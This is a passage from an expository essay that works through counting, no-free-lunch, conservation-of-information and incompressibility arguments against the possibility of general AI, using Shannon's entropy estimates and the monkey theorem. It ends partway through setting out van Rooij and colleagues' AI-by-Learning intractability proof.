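# Counting arguments against general AI and the premises they need

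## What counting meaningful and meaningless strings proves

A counting argument infers that a search is unlikely to succeed because only a small share of the possibilities are successes. Creationists have long used such arguments against evolution, and some writers now use them against artificial intelligence. *Counting Arguments and AI* (Gyges, 2026) breaks the biological version into three steps: count the possible states of something, such as the amino acids in a protein; argue that only a tiny fraction of those states function at all; and conclude that nobody could find them at random. In the AI version, the states are computer programs or settings of a neural network's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes), and the search is for general capability, meaning competence across a wide and open-ended range of cognitive tasks rather than at one fixed task.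 Hardly anyone disputes that almost every possible program does nothing useful. Whether a search must therefore fail is a separate question, and strings of letters are a good place to study it because they are fairly easy to count.

Suppose a typist strikes keys at random, hoping to produce a sentence. The search space is the set of all candidates her search could return, here every string of the chosen length. The success set contains the candidates that count as a success, here the meaningful strings. The sampling distribution gives the probability that the search draws each candidate. If the typist is equally likely to hit every key, each string has the same probability and the distribution is uniform, but a sampling distribution doesn't have to be uniform.

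A search is blind when the results of earlier trials do not affect later ones, and guided when they do. This distinction is different from the one between random and orderly. Suppose the typist still strikes keys at random, but an assistant holding the wanted text tells her after each stroke whether to keep the letter. The search is now guided, because each new attempt starts from the letters she has kept. A machine that prints all strings in alphabetical order is searching blindly but not randomly. Gyges makes the same distinction in biology. Mutation is random, but which mutations persist depends on survival and reproduction, so evolution as a whole is not a random draw.

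### How small the share is

The 26 letters and the space can form 27^100 strings of 100 characters, or about 10^143. Nobody can list the English ones, so people usually estimate their number from the entropy of English, which is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the next character for someone who knows the text so far.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the entropy of English in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He had a subject guess passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson one character at a time, and recorded how many guesses each character took. When the subject could see the 100 preceding letters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. An identical twin of the guesser could rebuild the passage from the guess numbers, so they contain all of its information, and their entropy is an upper bound on the entropy of the text. Shannon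 also derived a lower bound from the frequencies of the guess numbers. With 100 letters of context, the bounds were 1.3 and 0.6 bits per character, which he summarized as "of the order of one bit per letter". He proved the lower bound only for an ideal predictor, which a human is not, though rough calculations persuaded him that other slack in the bound more than made up for this. The samples were also small, with 100 characters for each length of context.

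At one bit per character, a string of 100 characters carries 100 bits, so there are about 2^100, or 10^30, typical English strings of that length. They make up about 10^-113 of the search space. Improbability in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the chance that one trial succeeds, so a chance of one in a thousand is about 10 bits. An English-like string of 100 characters has an improbability of about 375 bits. Shannon's own bounds on the bits per character put the share between 10^-125 and 10^-104.

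Later measurements roughly agree with his figure. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, objected that bounds from guessing cannot converge on the true value except in degenerate cases, so they had subjects bet on the next symbol at odds of 27 for 1. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, report the result as an upper bound of 1.25 bits per character on the same text. Language models now do the guessing. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a rate of 2.56 nats (natural-log units) per token, the chunk of text a model handles as one unit. At three to four characters per token, that is between 0.9 and 1.2 bits per character. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports 0.77 bits per character for long-form prose from Project Gutenberg, using the same 27 symbols and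 no language model in the estimator.

The estimate of 10^30, or 2^100, is probably too low for a passage with no preceding text, because it assigns one bit to every character, although the opening letters are much harder to guess than later ones. Shannon's upper and lower bounds are 4.03 and 3.19 bits for the first character, and 2.1 and 1.2 for the fifteenth. Adding up his bounds, and allowing each later character any value between those for the fifteenth and the hundredth, gives a total of between 74 and 216 bits for the whole string. That means 10^22 to 10^65 meaningful strings, or between 10^-121 and 10^-78 of all possible strings.

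For longer texts, the correction goes in the opposite direction. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how many bits per character four models, either openly available or trained for the study, need as the context grows. On web text, the figure is within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters and keeps falling slowly up to about 10,000, with no sign of levelling off. Poetry takes more bits per character and seems to reach a plateau. Each added character multiplies the number of possible strings by 27, but multiplies the number of English-like strings by a smaller and smaller factor, so over long stretches of prose the English-like share shrinks somewhat faster than the one-bit estimate implies.

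The 10^30 strings are English-like, in the sense that they have the statistics of the English that people write. A string can look like English in every measurable respect and still be nonsense or break off halfway through a thought, so the count includes meaningless strings. It also leaves out strings that make perfect sense but that hardly anybody would write, because entropy weights each text by how often it occurs. The logarithm of the number of possible texts can never be smaller than the entropy and may be much larger. Strictly, then, the entropy gives a lower limit on the number of strings that English allows, whereas a counting argument needs an upper limit on the number of successes.

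### What a budget of trials can cover

Suppose each trial succeeds with probability at most p, and the search budget is N, the number of trials that the available time and computing power allow. The chance that at least one trial succeeds is at most the sum of the separate chances, and so at most Np, whether or not the trials are independent. (If they are independent and each succeeds with probability exactly p, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is slightly less than Np when Np is small.) N trials can make up for about log2 N bits of improbability, and each further bit halves the bound on the chance of success.

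To make 10^40 trials, which cover 133 bits, a machine would have to run about 2 × 10^22 trials a second for the present age of the universe. An English-like string of 100 characters requires 375 bits, so the machine would succeed with a probability of at most about 10^-73. With 10^120 trials, which cover 399 bits, Np is around ten million, so the bound no longer excludes anything, and uniform typing should produce millions of English-like strings. With the one-bit estimate, 10^40 trials reach strings of about 35 characters and 10^120 trials reach about 106, so multiplying the number of trials by 10^80 adds only about seventy characters.

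The infinite monkey theorem uses the same formula but lets N grow without limit. If p is above zero, however small, (1 − p)^N then goes to zero, so a monkey that types forever will produce the works of Shakespeare with probability 1. In *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem*, Woodcock and Falletta (2024) examined what happens when both the number of monkeys and the time are finite. They assumed a keyboard with 30 keys, each equally likely at every keystroke regardless of earlier ones. In N keystrokes, a target text of L characters can start at any of N − L + 1 positions, with a probability of 1 in 30^L at each. Adding these probabilities counts a sequence with two copies of the target twice, so they correct the sum by alternately subtracting and adding terms for two copies, three copies and so on. For long targets these corrections hardly matter, and the expected wait is close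 to 30^L keystrokes.

The typists are chimpanzees, each pressing one key a second for a working life of 10^9 seconds, a little over 30 years. The population stays at today's 200,000 until the heat death of the universe, which the paper puts 10^100 years from now. This allows 6.4 × 10^103 working lives.

| Target text | Expected keystrokes | Chance within one chimpanzee's life | Chance before heat death |
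|---|---|---|---|
| "Bananas" | 2.2 × 10^10 | about 5% | practically 1 |
| "I chimp, therefore I am" | 9.4 × 10^33 | 10^-25 | practically 1 |
| *Curious George* (about 1,800 words) | 10^15,155 | 10^-15,146 | 6.4 × 10^-15,043 |
| *Planet of the Apes* (about 83,000 words) | 10^698,826 | 10^-698,817 | 6.4 × 10^-698,714 |
| All of Shakespeare (884,647 words) | 10^7,448,366 | 10^-7,448,357 | 6.4 × 10^-7,448,254 |

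Woodcock and Falletta conclude that the infinite monkey theorem is misleading for a finite universe. That seems right, though the theorem is still true, because it concerns the limit of infinitely many keystrokes. Their whole population of chimpanzees makes about 6 × 10^112 keystrokes before the universe ends, enough to produce a prescribed text of about 76 characters, while one chimpanzee typing for a lifetime can produce about six characters.

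These figures are for typing one text fixed in advance, which is far harder than typing any one of the many texts that would do. If the same chimpanzees used a keyboard with Shannon's 27 symbols, they would make about 2^375 keystrokes in total, and a random string of 100 characters has about a 1 in 2^375 chance of being English-like. They would therefore have slightly less than an even chance of typing an English-like passage of that length, but no realistic prospect of typing *Curious George*.

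### The five premises

The bound is a theorem, and within its conditions there is nothing to argue about. To get from "successes are a tiny share of the search space" to "the search will fail", one has to add that the conditions hold. There are five:

1. The sampling distribution gives successes no more than their share of the search space.
2. The success set has a known upper bound, and the bound is small.
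3. Trials teach nothing, so that p does not rise as the search goes on.
4. The budget is far below 1/p.
5. There is no indirect route, such as finding a short learning program that then builds the rest.

The conclusion follows from all five premises together. If we drop any one of them, the typist can succeed, and we can show this using only the same strings.

Suppose the typist is still entirely blind but hits some keys more often than others. Shannon calculated how much entropy English appears to have when only letter frequencies are considered, then pairs of letters, then triples, then whole words. These values also measure how well a typist would do if she chose symbols using the same statistics. If she types single letters at their English frequencies, her chance of producing a particular typical English passage of 100 characters is about 2^-403, up from 2^-475 when every key is equally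 likely. Multiplying that probability by the 2^100 such passages gives her chance of producing any of them, about 2^-303.

| How the typist draws | Bits per character | Chance that 100 characters come out English-like |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 symbols equally likely | 4.76 | 10^-113 |
| Single letters at English frequencies | 4.03 | 10^-91 |
| Each letter in view of the one before | 3.32 | 10^-70 |
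| Each letter in view of the two before | 3.1 | 10^-63 |
| Whole words at English frequencies | 2.14 | 10^-34 |

The results are rough, but the trend is clear. With 10^40 trials, the uniform typist has almost no chance of producing an English-like passage, while a typist who draws whole words independently, without feedback, should produce several hundred thousand. The search space and the success set are the same in every row. A departure from uniformity can also lower the chance of success. In 2002, a university team gave a keyboard to six macaques at Paignton Zoo in England, and they produced five pages, largely of the letter S.

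The size of the success set depends on what counts as a success. About 98% of all strings of 100 characters contain the letter e, so a random search would find one almost immediately. For text, we can at least put an upper limit on the number of meaningful strings. Shannon's formula for word frequencies implies a vocabulary of 8,727 words with an average length of 4.5 letters, and a string of 100 characters has room for about eighteen of them. Allowing the words in any order, whether or not they make sense, gives roughly 10^72 strings, a share of 10^-71. A vocabulary ten times as large would raise the share to 10^-53 at most, and admitting a hundred other languages of similar size would add two more orders of magnitude. Even then, 10^40 uniform trials would be very unlikely to find a meaningful string. The rarity premise is therefore safe for text of this length, because we can calculate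 an upper limit. Other search spaces, such as programs and network weights, need separate arguments for their limits.

Feedback makes the largest difference. Suppose the typist again has her assistant, who lets her keep each correct letter. A random stroke is right once in 27 tries, so she needs 27 strokes per position on average and about 2,700 for a prescribed string of 100 characters. Blind typing would take around 10^143 attempts. Shannon also ran a version of this game, in which the subject was told when a guess was wrong and tried again. Of 102 symbols, the subject got 79 on the first guess and 8 on the second, and only 8 took more than five. The subject had knowledge of English as well as feedback, so two of the premises did not hold.

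A well-publicised stunt shows how easily a report of random typing can hide this step. In 2011 the programmer Jesse Anderson announced that millions of simulated monkeys on Amazon's servers had almost reproduced the works of Shakespeare. Language Log's *A few million monkeys (yawn)* dismissed the claim as "self-promoting nonsense" because his program generated random groups of nine characters and checked each against the plays. According to GovLoop's *A Million Monkeys Demonstrate the Power of Hadoop*, the program produced 7.5 trillion groups in a month and a half, out of about 5.4 trillion possible ones, and the last play it completed was *The Taming of the Shrew*. (If the draws were uniform and independent, that many would have missed about a quarter of the possible groups, so the account is incomplete.) No trial had to get more than nine letters right, which is 42 bits. On Woodcock and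 Falletta's figures, the complete works as a single target come to roughly 25 million bits. As a search for the whole text, Anderson's was guided, because each new candidate was everything matched so far plus one new group.

Whether random typing is likely to produce a given string depends on the number of trials as well as the probability per trial. The word "bananas" has a one in 22 billion chance of appearing at any given position, yet a single chimpanzee has a 5% chance of typing it in its lifetime. For a 100-character passage, success goes from unlikely to likely somewhere between 10^40 and 10^120 trials. For a whole book, no physically realistic number of trials comes close to being enough.

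The last premise excludes shortcuts. The string "ab" repeated fifty times has a 1 in 10^143 chance of being typed directly, the same as any other 100-character string. But suppose the keyboard is connected to a computer that runs whatever is typed as a program, in a language that accepts the instruction "print ab fifty times". That instruction has only 20 characters, so the chance of typing it is about 1 in 10^29. A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. When this is small, a search among programs can reach the string much sooner than a search among strings.

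Ordinary English has no such short recipe. But the typist might hit on a program that reads a library and then writes text like what it has read. She would then need only enough attempts to find the learning program, because the library would supply the rest. What the program learns from the library depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. After "ababab", any of the 27 symbols could come next without contradicting what the program has seen. A program that expects the pattern to continue will type "a". A program with no inductive bias would have no reason to prefer any symbol, so its output would again be random typing.

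## The case that no search beats chance without outside information

The typist with a library got around the counting argument because somebody had written the library and her program was built on the assumption that patterns continue. A defender of the argument can accept this and ask where the library and the assumption came from. The defender's claim is that any search that beats chance must use outside information about its target, and that getting this information is at least as hard as finding the target blindly. Advocates of intelligent design, the position that living things show evidence of deliberate planning, have developed this argument in the most detail. Much of their mathematics is correct, so the dispute is mainly about what follows from it.

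### Mutual information

Eric Holloway, an electrical engineer, gives a short version of the view in Mind Matters' *Artificial intelligence is impossible* (2018). He first objects that Shannon's measure does not capture what we ordinarily mean by information. A lecturer who flipped a coin and called out the results would produce a great deal of Shannon information but tell the audience nothing useful. Holloway prefers mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. For example, a sign at a fork in the road has mutual information with the way home.

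He then cites Leonid Levin's law of independence conservation, under which no combination of random and deterministic processing can increase mutual information. Every computer program is such a combination, so no program can create mutual information. Holloway argues that the person who designed the road sign did create some, so people can do something that no artificial intelligence can. This argument supports the same conclusion about search as the counting arguments do, because it implies that a searcher cannot learn where the target is through processing alone. It is not itself a counting argument, because it doesn't depend on how many strings are meaningful.

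The law is true, and it has a simple form. Let W be the way home, S the sign, and R anything that a program computes from S, possibly using coin flips that have nothing to do with W. Then R cannot carry more information about W than S does. If both branches are equally likely, a legible sign carries one bit about the way home, and a program that photographs it gets at most one bit. If there is no sign or other clue, the program gets no information about the way home, however well it is designed.

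But a program can get clues. With a map and a satellite receiver, it could work out the way home for itself. The designer of the sign also had no idea where the branches led until he looked at a map or asked someone. Holloway's conclusion requires people to gain information about the world without taking any in, which the road sign doesn't show. The argument supports only the weaker claim that information about a target has to come from somewhere other than the processing.

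### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a version of this claim for search. They consider a finite set X of candidates and a finite set Y of possible scores. A problem is a function f that gives every candidate a score, so there are |Y|^|X| possible problems. A search algorithm looks up the scores of candidates one at a time. It can use all the scores so far to choose the next candidate, but it never looks up the same one twice. Let d be a particular sequence of m scores, and let a and b be any two algorithms. Then

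Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, b),

where the sums run over all possible problems. In words, every algorithm is equally likely, on average over all problems, to produce any given sequence of scores. Any measure of performance that depends only on the scores therefore has the same average for all algorithms. We might expect an algorithm that moves towards higher scores to find a maximum faster than one that moves towards lower scores. Averaged over all functions it does not, and neither does better than querying at random.

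With three candidates and the scores 0 and 1, there are only eight functions, so we can check this by hand. Suppose we want to find a candidate with score 1. Whatever the order of queries, the first query succeeds for four functions, the second for two more and the third for one more. The eighth function is 0 everywhere. If we know that the scores never decrease from candidate 1 to candidate 3, only four functions remain (000, 001, 011 and 111), and the order of queries matters a great deal.

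| First query | Successes among all eight functions | Among the four non-decreasing functions | Among the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Candidate 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Candidate 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

A searcher who starts with candidate 3 succeeds on the first try in three of the four cases, while one who starts with candidate 1 does so in only one. On the remaining four functions the advantage is exactly reversed, as the theorem requires.

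The proof is essentially a count. After an algorithm has looked up some candidates, consider all the functions that agree with the scores so far. Among them, every possible score occurs equally often at each untried candidate, so the known scores are no guide to the rest. Häggström (2005), in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, makes the same point with probability. Picking a function uniformly from all possible functions is equivalent to picking each candidate's score independently, just as giving all 36 outcomes of two dice the same probability is equivalent to rolling two fair, independent dice. The theorem thus supplies one of the counting argument's five premises, that trials give no information about untried candidates, by assuming that no score is related to any other.

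Wolpert and Macready acknowledge that any class of problems a practitioner faces "will not have a flat prior", and say they chose the uniform distribution more for theoretical than for practical reasons. But they argue that the existence of structure does not by itself justify choosing one algorithm over another, because somebody has to know the structure and build it into the algorithm. If we average over all possible distributions of problems, instead of over all problems, the algorithms again perform equally well.

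In the three-candidate case, suppose we know that the scores run in one direction, but each direction is equally likely. Each first query then succeeds half the time, so starting with candidate 3 no longer helps. On the second query, a searcher who has tried one end still gains a small advantage by trying the other. Wolpert and Macready describe performance geometrically, as how well an algorithm is aligned with the distribution of problems it is used on. In their view, years of research on the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities, have produced algorithms aligned with the instances that interest researchers.

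William Dembski, a mathematician and the leading theorist of intelligent design, applied the theorem to evolution in his 2002 book *No Free Lunch*. In Häggström's reconstruction of the argument, a genome as long as the human one has about three billion base pairs, which allows roughly 10^1,800,000,000 sequences. Häggström guesses that the share producing anything like a large animal or plant is somewhere between 10^-1,000 and 10^-1,000,000,000, and he agrees that blind search would never find one. The theorem then seems to imply that no other algorithm can expect to do better, unless somebody has fitted the algorithm to the problem or vice versa. Dembski concludes that an intelligent designer did the fitting.

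### Active information and the search for a search

Dembski and Robert Marks, an electrical engineer, later developed a measure of how much help a search has received. *Conservation of Information in Search* (Dembski and Marks 2009) defines this measure, called active information, as log2(q/p), where p is the chance that a blind search succeeds and q is the chance that the actual search does. It is the improbability, in bits, that the search has overcome.

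Their example is a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. There are 100,000 combinations, so eight different tries have a 0.00008 probability of opening it, an improbability of 13.6 bits. If a burglar learns that all five digits are even, only 3,125 combinations remain, her chance rises to 0.00256, and the improbability falls to 8.6 bits. She has 5 bits of active information, one for each wheel. If her informant is wrong and the digits are all odd, she will certainly fail, and the active information is minus infinity.

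Dembski and Marks count knowledge of how the lock works as active information, as well as knowledge of the combination. A burglar who hears a click whenever a wheel reaches the right digit can open the lock after testing at most 50 wheel positions, although nobody has told her any of the digits. They also count repeated attempts, so 1,024 blind tries have about ten bits more active information than a single try. A search can therefore have a positive log2(q/p), meaning that it does better than one blind draw, without anyone having given it the answer.

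They next ask how a searcher finds a good search. Dembski (2006) argued in *The Conservation of Information* that nonrandom searches "do not magically materialize", and that somebody has to find them through a further search. In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks (2010) then tried to prove that this further search is at least as hard as the original one. They represent a search by its probability of ending at each candidate, so two procedures with the same probabilities count as the same search, whatever steps they take. With K candidates, a search is a list of K non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Suppose we draw a search uniformly at random from all such lists.

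The average chance of success over all the lists is exactly p, the same as for blind search. So at most a fraction p/q of them can succeed with probability q or more, since a larger fraction would push the average above p. If we draw a search at random, the chance of getting one this good is therefore at most p/q, and finding it takes at least log2(q/p) bits of information. The search provides only that much active information, so there is no net gain.

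Finding a good search is usually much harder than finding the target directly. When one of K candidates is the target, the share of searches that find it with probability q or more is exactly (1 − q)^(K−1). On a grid of 16 squares, finding one square by blind search has an improbability of 4 bits. Only one search in 32,768 has at least an even chance of finding that square, so finding such a search has an improbability of 15 bits. For the lock, finding such a search has an improbability of about 100,000 bits, while guessing the combination directly has one of fewer than 17. This is what Dembski and Marks mean when they claim that the difficulty grows exponentially with the active information required.

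The theorem requires a uniform distribution over searches. Dembski and Marks defend this distribution with what they call Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, also known as the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities among which we have no reason to choose. The summary in Dembski's blog post *New Dembski-Marks Paper* (2009) describes this principle as an underlying foundation of conservation of information. Dembski and Marks have a second defence in case good searches are in fact more likely than the uniform distribution allows. The distribution over searches would then itself be special, and we could ask how it was chosen from among all possible distributions over searches. They prove that uniformity at any level of this hierarchy yields uniformity at every level below, so any advantage in the original search must have entered at a higher level.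 Dembski still defends conservation of information in a podcast series that begins with ID The Future's *Bill Dembski Reveals the Hidden Cost of Information* (2026).

Marks and Dembski claim more than their mathematics supports when they remark that, if nothing is known about the target, any nonuniform search will on average perform worse than random search. The blog post *On a Remark by Robert J. Marks and William A. Dembski* (2012) calls this surprising, because the no-free-lunch tradition suggests that the two should perform equally well. Suppose a search opens the left of two boxes with probability 3/4 and the right with probability 1/4, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. It finds the prize half the time, as often as random search would. But its average active information is negative because that measure averages logarithms, and half of log2(1.5) plus half of log2(0.5) is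 about −0.21 bits.

### Whether anyone draws a search at random

The critics mostly do not contest the theorems. The biologist Joe Felsenstein and the computer scientist Tom English responded to a later paper by Dembski, Marks and Winston Ewert. In a follow-up post on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015), they grant that the theorems are correct but dispute what follows from them. Their main objection, which *Fitness surfaces and searches* (Felsenstein and English, 2015) sets out at length, is that almost none of the "searches" in the uniform distribution resemble anything that happens in nature. Most ignore fitness altogether, and some move towards lower fitness, whereas evolving populations tend to move towards higher fitness.

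They illustrate this with an imaginary organism whose genome is 1,000 DNA bases long. At each step it examines the 3,000 sequences that differ from its own in one base, and moves to the fittest if that is an improvement. The target is the single fittest sequence. After one step from a random start, the organism's chance of having reached the target is 3,001 times that of one random draw. But comparing it with one draw overstates its advantage, because it has examined 3,001 sequences, and drawing 3,001 different sequences at random would give the same chance. For this reason, Wolpert and Macready count every neighbour that an algorithm looks up.

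The same goes for a result from English's simulations. On a "white noise" surface, where each sequence's fitness is independently random, the climber typically stopped at a peak higher than 99.98% of all sequences. But the best of 5,000 random sequences would also be higher than about 99.98% of all sequences, and the climber looks up the fitness of thousands of sequences at every step. The no-free-lunch theorem holds for white noise surfaces, so climbing should bring no benefit over random sampling with the same number of lookups.

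Hill climbing has an enormous advantage over chance on a smooth surface, even though the space is as large and the target as rare as on the white-noise surface. If the surface has no local peaks and every uphill step leads closer to the target, Felsenstein and English calculate that about 1.2 × 10^107 starting sequences lead to the target within 49 steps. That is still a negligible share of the 10^602 possible sequences. But if each base contributes to fitness independently of the others, the climber can correct one base at every step and reach the top from any starting point within 1,000 steps, after looking up at most about three million sequences.

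Felsenstein and English think that physics makes real fitness surfaces closer to the smooth kind. Interactions between distant parts of a system are usually weak, so changing one base seldom disrupts the effects of all the others. On a white-noise surface, changing one base is as disruptive as changing all of them. *How objective is objective Bayesianism and how Bayesian?* compares the uniform distribution over fitness surfaces, which makes it almost certain that a surface has no structure at all, to a uniform distribution over images, which makes it almost certain that a picture is just grey. Assuming uniformity is therefore a very confident claim about biology, even though it looks neutral. Häggström made this point in a 2007 exchange with Dembski and Marks, recorded in The Panda's Thumb's *Häggström* (2007), where he argued that a uniform distribution is itself a model assumption. A critic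 quoted in The Panda's Thumb's *Another smackdown of Dembski & Marks* (2009) adds that scientists judge such assumptions by how well they predict and describe, not by their distance from uniformity.

Dembski and Marks can reply that this only moves the problem. If physics makes surfaces smooth, then on their accounting the laws of physics contain the active information, and somebody should explain why we have those laws. Felsenstein and English answer that this is a question for cosmologists. I think the critics are right as far as search is concerned, because a search can succeed on a smooth surface whether or not anyone can explain why the surface is smooth.

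Conservation of information does not count against artificial intelligence even if we accept it completely. Dembski and Marks acknowledge that an algorithm can still perform better than average on a specific class of problems, and they attribute such performance to programmers who build their knowledge into the algorithm. Engineers who try to build a generally capable machine supply information through both the design and the data. The law would affect who deserves credit for the machine's abilities. To prove the machine impossible, one would also have to show that people and data cannot supply enough information, which the theorems do not cover.

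### Incompressible strings and the Infinite Choice Barrier

Another impossibility argument starts by counting programs. There are 2^n strings of n bits. A string that can be shortened by at least 20 bits has a program of at most n − 20 bits, and there are only 2^(n−19) − 1 programs that short, including the empty one. Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than 2^-19 of n-bit strings, or one in 500,000, can be shortened this much. This holds for every length n and every programming language. Almost all strings are therefore incompressible or nearly so, meaning that their Kolmogorov complexity is about as large as their length.

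*AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)*, posted in July 2025 under the name ICBTheory, is the third in a series of self-published papers on what the author calls the Infinite Choice Barrier. The series argues for the barrier from computability, entropy and, in the third paper, Kolmogorov complexity. According to the abstract, many real-world problems are "formally incompressible and thus unlearnable by any finite algorithm", particularly those involving social meaning and shifting contexts. The shortest description of such a problem is the problem itself, so there is no general rule to learn from it, and more data or computing power would not help.

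The argument is right that no learner can predict an incompressible sequence much better than chance, because the part already seen gives no usable hint about the rest. The incompressibility count also shows that nearly all sequences are like this. But the argument also needs the premise that the problems people care about resemble typical sequences, and the count does not support that premise. English text is a counterexample, since Shannon's estimate of about one bit per character means that ordinary prose is highly compressible. Nearly everything people write is compressible in this way, which a count of all possible strings cannot show.

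The author would have to show that particular problems are incompressible. But Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, proved that every consistent formal system has a fixed limit above which it cannot prove the complexity of any specific string to lie, although almost all long strings have complexity above that limit. So nobody can deduce that a large body of data about social life is incompressible. Failing to compress the data does not prove it either, because a better compressor might succeed.

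Commenters raised a further difficulty as soon as ICBTheory posted the abstract. People learn to handle social meaning reasonably well, which they could not do if it were incompressible. One commenter asked whether the human brain was supposed to do something infinite. Another pointed out that the laws of physics seem to allow a simulation of the brain, though it would take an absurd amount of computation, and that the impossibility proof would have to rule this out. A defender can answer that human thought is not computation, but then the conclusion would rest mostly on that claim and very little on the incompressibility count.

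The general theorem of the series has a similar weakness. Under this theorem, for every computable method and every size of error, there is some problem on which the method errs by at least that much. Even if this is true, it shows only that no program is nearly perfect on every problem in an infinite collection. A program could still be competent across a very wide range of problems. As a commenter noted, humans have never shown that they can choose almost optimally on infinitely many tasks either. Ruling out human-level performance would require showing that there are problems on which people succeed and every program fails.

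### How much structure helps

Gyges argues that the no-free-lunch theorems would matter in practice only if the problems we wanted to solve were random draws from all possible problems. This rules out the uniform distribution as a model of real problems, but does not answer Wolpert and Macready's warning that structure is useless to a searcher who does not know what it is. Perhaps each kind of problem has its own structure, which people have to discover and build into the search method every time. A general learning method would then be unattainable even if real problems are not random.

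In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter argue that one very general bias, towards simple explanations, is enough for every domain with any structure to find. They also give a classification method that, under certain assumptions, performs well on all compressible problems.

A simpler case shows why this can work. Suppose a learner has to predict a long sequence of yes-or-no answers, and learns after each prediction whether it was right. It gives each possible rule a starting weight of 2^-L, where L is the rule's length in bits, in a code for which the weights add up to at most 1. At each step it predicts whatever the rules with the most total weight predict, and afterwards discards every rule that was wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight. A correct rule of k bits starts with a weight of 2^-k and never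 loses it, so the learner can make at most k mistakes. With a rule of 1,000 bits and a million predictions, it makes no more than 1,000 mistakes, where a coin would make about 500,000. Nobody told the learner which rule was correct or what the problem was about. It only had to expect that some fairly short rule would work. (The calculation ignores the computing time needed to try all the rules, which would be impossibly long.)

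Whether real data are simple enough for this to matter is an empirical question. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (Goldblum et al., 2023) reports that neural networks designed for one domain, such as computer vision, can compress datasets from seemingly unrelated domains. It also reports that language models tend to generate sequences of low complexity, even when their weights are still random. Successful compression is stronger evidence than a failure to compress would be for the opposite conclusion, because a short description that reproduces the data proves that the data are compressible. The results suggest that quite different kinds of problem share enough structure for one method to exploit, though they don't show that every problem is as simple as the ones tested.

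A preference for simplicity helps less in optimisation, where the aim is to find the candidate with the highest score. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2014), Tom Everitt, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter assumed that simpler functions are more probable than complicated ones. They proved that some algorithms then outperform others on average, which is the "free lunch" of the title, but they also proved severe limits on the size of this advantage.

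The trouble comes from needle-in-a-haystack functions, which score 1 at one candidate and 0 everywhere else. These functions are very simple, because with n candidates, describing one takes about log2 n bits for the needle's position plus a fixed number c of bits for the rest. Each therefore has a probability of at least about 2^-c/n, and all n of them together have a probability of at least about 2^-c, however large n is. An algorithm gets only zeros until it finds the needle, so it needs (n + 1)/2 queries on average over the possible positions. The average over all functions is thus at least about 2^-c × n/2. If c were 10, that would be nearly 500,000 queries for a billion candidates and nearly 500 million for a trillion.

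A preference for simple functions can reduce the average number of queries by at most a constant factor, so the average still grows in proportion to the size of the search space. Needle-in-a-haystack functions dominate this average, and an algorithm may still do very well on the many simple functions whose scores rise gradually towards a peak. But some problems that are simple to describe give a search no information about where the solution is, and for these the original count of candidates is a fair measure of the difficulty.

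## The claimed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned from data

In a needle-in-a-haystack problem, no search does much better than trying the candidates one by one, which is infeasible when there are too many. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that no feasible method can learn to behave like a human from examples of human behaviour either. They say they have proved that the task is intractable, meaning that it can be solved in principle, but not by any method whose number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n^3 steps (polynomial growth) needs a million, while one that takes 2^n steps (exponential growth) needs about 10^30.

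The authors, mostly cognitive scientists and computer scientists, grant computationalism, the view that human cognition is, or can be understood as, a form of computation. They criticise companies that present artificial general intelligence (AGI) as inevitable and near, and researchers who treat those companies' products as models of the mind. If the proof applied to human behaviour, it would be much stronger than a counting argument, because it allows the search to use feedback, shortcuts, perfect data and any learning method that anyone may ever invent.

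### Dr. Ingenia's task

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has far better working conditions than a real one. A distribution D describes what people do in different situations, and she can draw examples from it whenever she likes. Her data contain no measurement errors, irrelevant details or sampling bias. Real engineers mostly train on text from the internet, often without knowing who wrote it or in what situation. Dr. Ingenia can also use every present and future method of machine learning. A program that does what she wants exists, because the proof starts from the assumption that a computation produces human behaviour. The argument is that if she cannot find such a program, a real engineer has even less chance.

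They call her problem AI-by-Learning, and define it with these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | A situation, written as a string of n bits, so that there are 2^n possible situations |
| b | A behaviour, written as a string of m bits |
| B | The set of all possible behaviours |
| B_s | The behaviours that a human might display in situation s |
| A | A candidate algorithm, which takes a situation and returns a behaviour |
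| L_A | A program that describes A |
| K | The length of the longest program that Dr. Ingenia can store |
| ε(n) | The margin by which A has to beat chance |
| δ(n) | The probability with which her method has to produce such an A |

She is given K and a way of sampling from D. Her task is to find a program L_A, no longer than K, whose algorithm satisfies the following condition with probability at least δ(n) over the randomness in the sampling:

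Pr_{s∼D_n}[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that A does something a human might do in a situation drawn from D. The fraction on the right is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would be acceptable, which the proof assumes is the same for every situation. So A only has to do better than random behaviour by the margin ε(n).

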